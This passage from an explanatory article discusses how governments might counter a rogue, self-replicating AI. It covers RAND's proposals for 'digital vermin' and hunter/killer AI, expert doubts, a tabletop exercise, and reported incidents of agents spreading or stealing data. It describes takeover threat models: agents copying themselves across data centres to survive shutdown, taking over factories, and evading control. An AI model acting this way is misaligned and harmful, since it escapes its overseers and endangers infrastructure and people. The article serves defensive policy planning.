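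John Thickstun doubts that an AI could obtain enough computing power for a takeover, because advanced chips are scarce and governments restrict their export. He thinks it would need human help. Kevin Hamlen, who directs a cybersecurity institute at the University of Texas at Dallas, similarly says that criminals would need dedicated computing resources for a long time. These are strong objections to Vermeer's scenario, which assumes an extremely capable AI, but not to the possibility of a weak worm.

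Matt Chessen, who works at the same RAND centre as Vermeer, is much more pessimistic. "AI will outsmart us, outmaneuver us," he told CBS News, though he admitted that nobody knows how. His prediction is a weak answer to Thickstun and Hamlen without an explanation of how an AI would get around the shortage of chips.

### Using AI against a rogue AI

Vermeer's third option is to release narrow AI tools with little or no ability to act on goals of their own. He describes two kinds, one that takes computing power from the rogue AI and one that tries to remove the rogue AI.

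His RAND colleague Edward Geist came up with the first option, programs he calls "digital vermin". They would copy themselves from machine to machine and fill each one with useless calculations, leaving less computing power for the rogue AI. To do this, they would have to break into machines and adapt to new ones faster than the rogue AI could remove them. The Morris worm had a similar effect by accident, and it also made the machines unusable for their owners.

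The vermin would ideally have a kill switch so that people could remove them afterwards. Vermeer treats this as optional, partly because the rogue AI might find the switch and use it. Leaving it out may be reasonable if humanity's survival is at stake, but in a lesser emergency it would be reckless to release a second self-replicating program that no one could recall.

The other kind, "hunter/killer AI", would search for the rogue AI and delete it. It would have to be skilled enough to defeat an opponent that adapts, yet remain under human control. Vermeer suspects these requirements may be incompatible, because restrictions strong enough to keep the hunter safe could make it too weak to defeat the rogue AI.

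The hunter would have a great advantage in computing power. Its operators could give it whole data centres, while the rogue might have to rely on hijacked devices. Anthropic estimates that two million television boxes would have at most roughly the output of 40 data-centre chips, so a hunter could easily have thousands of times as much. But computing power would not get it into a device that was switched off, or one where the rogue had fixed the security hole it came in through.

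Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than a nuclear pulse or an internet shutdown, but calls them highly speculative. He also suggests combining the options, with AI tools first, then a shutdown, and a pulse only if everything else fails. However, a shutdown would keep the hunter AI from reaching new machines and its operators from ordering it to stop.

Chris Inglis, the first US National Cyber Director, similarly told the reporter of the Formosa Deportiva article that AI worms could serve good purposes. He said that recent "breakout events" had settled whether such worms were plausible, and that the better question was "how we will employ them, counter them" or combine them with other technologies. The Toronto experiment is better evidence that they are plausible than the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents in that attack did not copy their own models.

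In response to that experiment, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in *Import AI 467* (2026) that people may need to release AI agents onto the internet to act as "white blood cells" against hostile models. White blood cells belong to the body they protect, so the comparison better fits defensive agents that a company runs on its own network, where it can test them and switch them off. Agents released onto the internet would have to enter strangers' machines, as the counter-worm Welchia did.

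### The "Robot Insurgency" exercise

RAND has also tested how officials might respond to such an emergency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called "Robot Insurgency", which began in spring 2025. Vermeer is a co-author, so the exercise and his paper are not independent assessments of the threat.

The four groups had between 11 and 14 members, 50 in all if nobody took part twice. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Officials filled all 11 places in the last group but only one of 12 in the third, where most players were junior analysts. Each group played the senior members of the National Security Council, who had two hours to advise the president.

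In the first turn, the players learned that a huge cyberattack had struck vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people had died in Los Angeles, there were reports of similar attacks in other countries, and nobody knew who was responsible.

The second turn was set a week later. The players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories. They had no known motive and did not communicate.

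The players' choices in the first turn depended on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first to stop China from moving elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Form a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI agent | Work quickly with China to lock down networks |

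The United States could hardly prepare to fight China and cooperate closely with it at the same time, so a wrong guess about who was responsible could have been disastrous. The players also said uncertainty about further attacks would make them favour more aggressive action. They found a few steps worth taking whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised, strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

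The players in the scenario got an answer after a week, which is optimistic. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI took nine days from the first theft of data to discover that its own agents were involved. Those agents were still running on OpenAI's computers, which should have made them easier to identify than agents that had spread around the world.

Smith and colleagues list many things that the players wanted but did not have:

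- a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly and find out where it came from, probably with help from AI companies;
- a list of vulnerable infrastructure, and a way to shut down particular systems without shutting down everything;
- communications that the AI could not have compromised;
- backup systems for essential services such as food, finance and health care;
- a private channel to the Chinese government, set up before any crisis;
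- a means of attacking the AI.

Their ideas for attacking the AI ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Some of them thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that the public would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

Some players thought shutdown switches would have to be physically built into robots and other devices, because a compromised device might ignore an order sent over the network. The government would need many manufacturers to cooperate, including foreign ones. Players in two of the groups also raised concerns about security and civil rights.

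Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to the rogue AI. This is weak evidence about a real outbreak, because in their scenario the AI had already spread almost everywhere. Their list of missing capabilities is more useful, because fast analysis, secure communications and backup systems would also help against an ordinary botnet or a hostile state.

### Planning for the worst case

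One criticism of such plans is that they start from an extreme case and overlook more likely emergencies. Jonas Guan and other specialists interviewed for the article in Formosa Deportiva said that an AI worm should not be anyone's greatest fear about AI. They said that strong passwords and two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, would stop most worms. A government that prepared mainly for a global takeover might neglect these precautions. It might also take a drastic measure too soon, as the exercise suggests frightened officials could.

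The usual objection to local measures is that they fail if copies survive elsewhere. Vox points out that leading models already run in several data centres at once, and that a rogue AI could copy itself to more servers before people switched it off.

This is a serious problem for any country acting alone. Suppose a worm doubles every three days, and countries with 80% of the infected machines clean all of them on the same day while the others do nothing. If the cleaned machines are still vulnerable, the worm will return to its old numbers in about a week. If their owners have also fixed the security holes, the worm can grow only in the countries that did nothing. Local measures can therefore work without a global shutdown, provided enough places take part and the cleaned machines stay protected.

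The global options could also leave copies behind. An electromagnetic pulse would miss well-shielded machines and unplugged drives, and a shutdown would not delete anything. Only the hunter AI would be designed to remove every copy, and nobody has shown that it could.

Vermeer recommends preventing such a crisis and planning with other countries beforehand, so that each can act quickly in its own territory instead of relying on the United States to do something drastic alone. The PlugX campaign worked in roughly this way but took more than a year to reach ten countries, so governments would have to agree on permissions and contacts well before an AI worm appeared.
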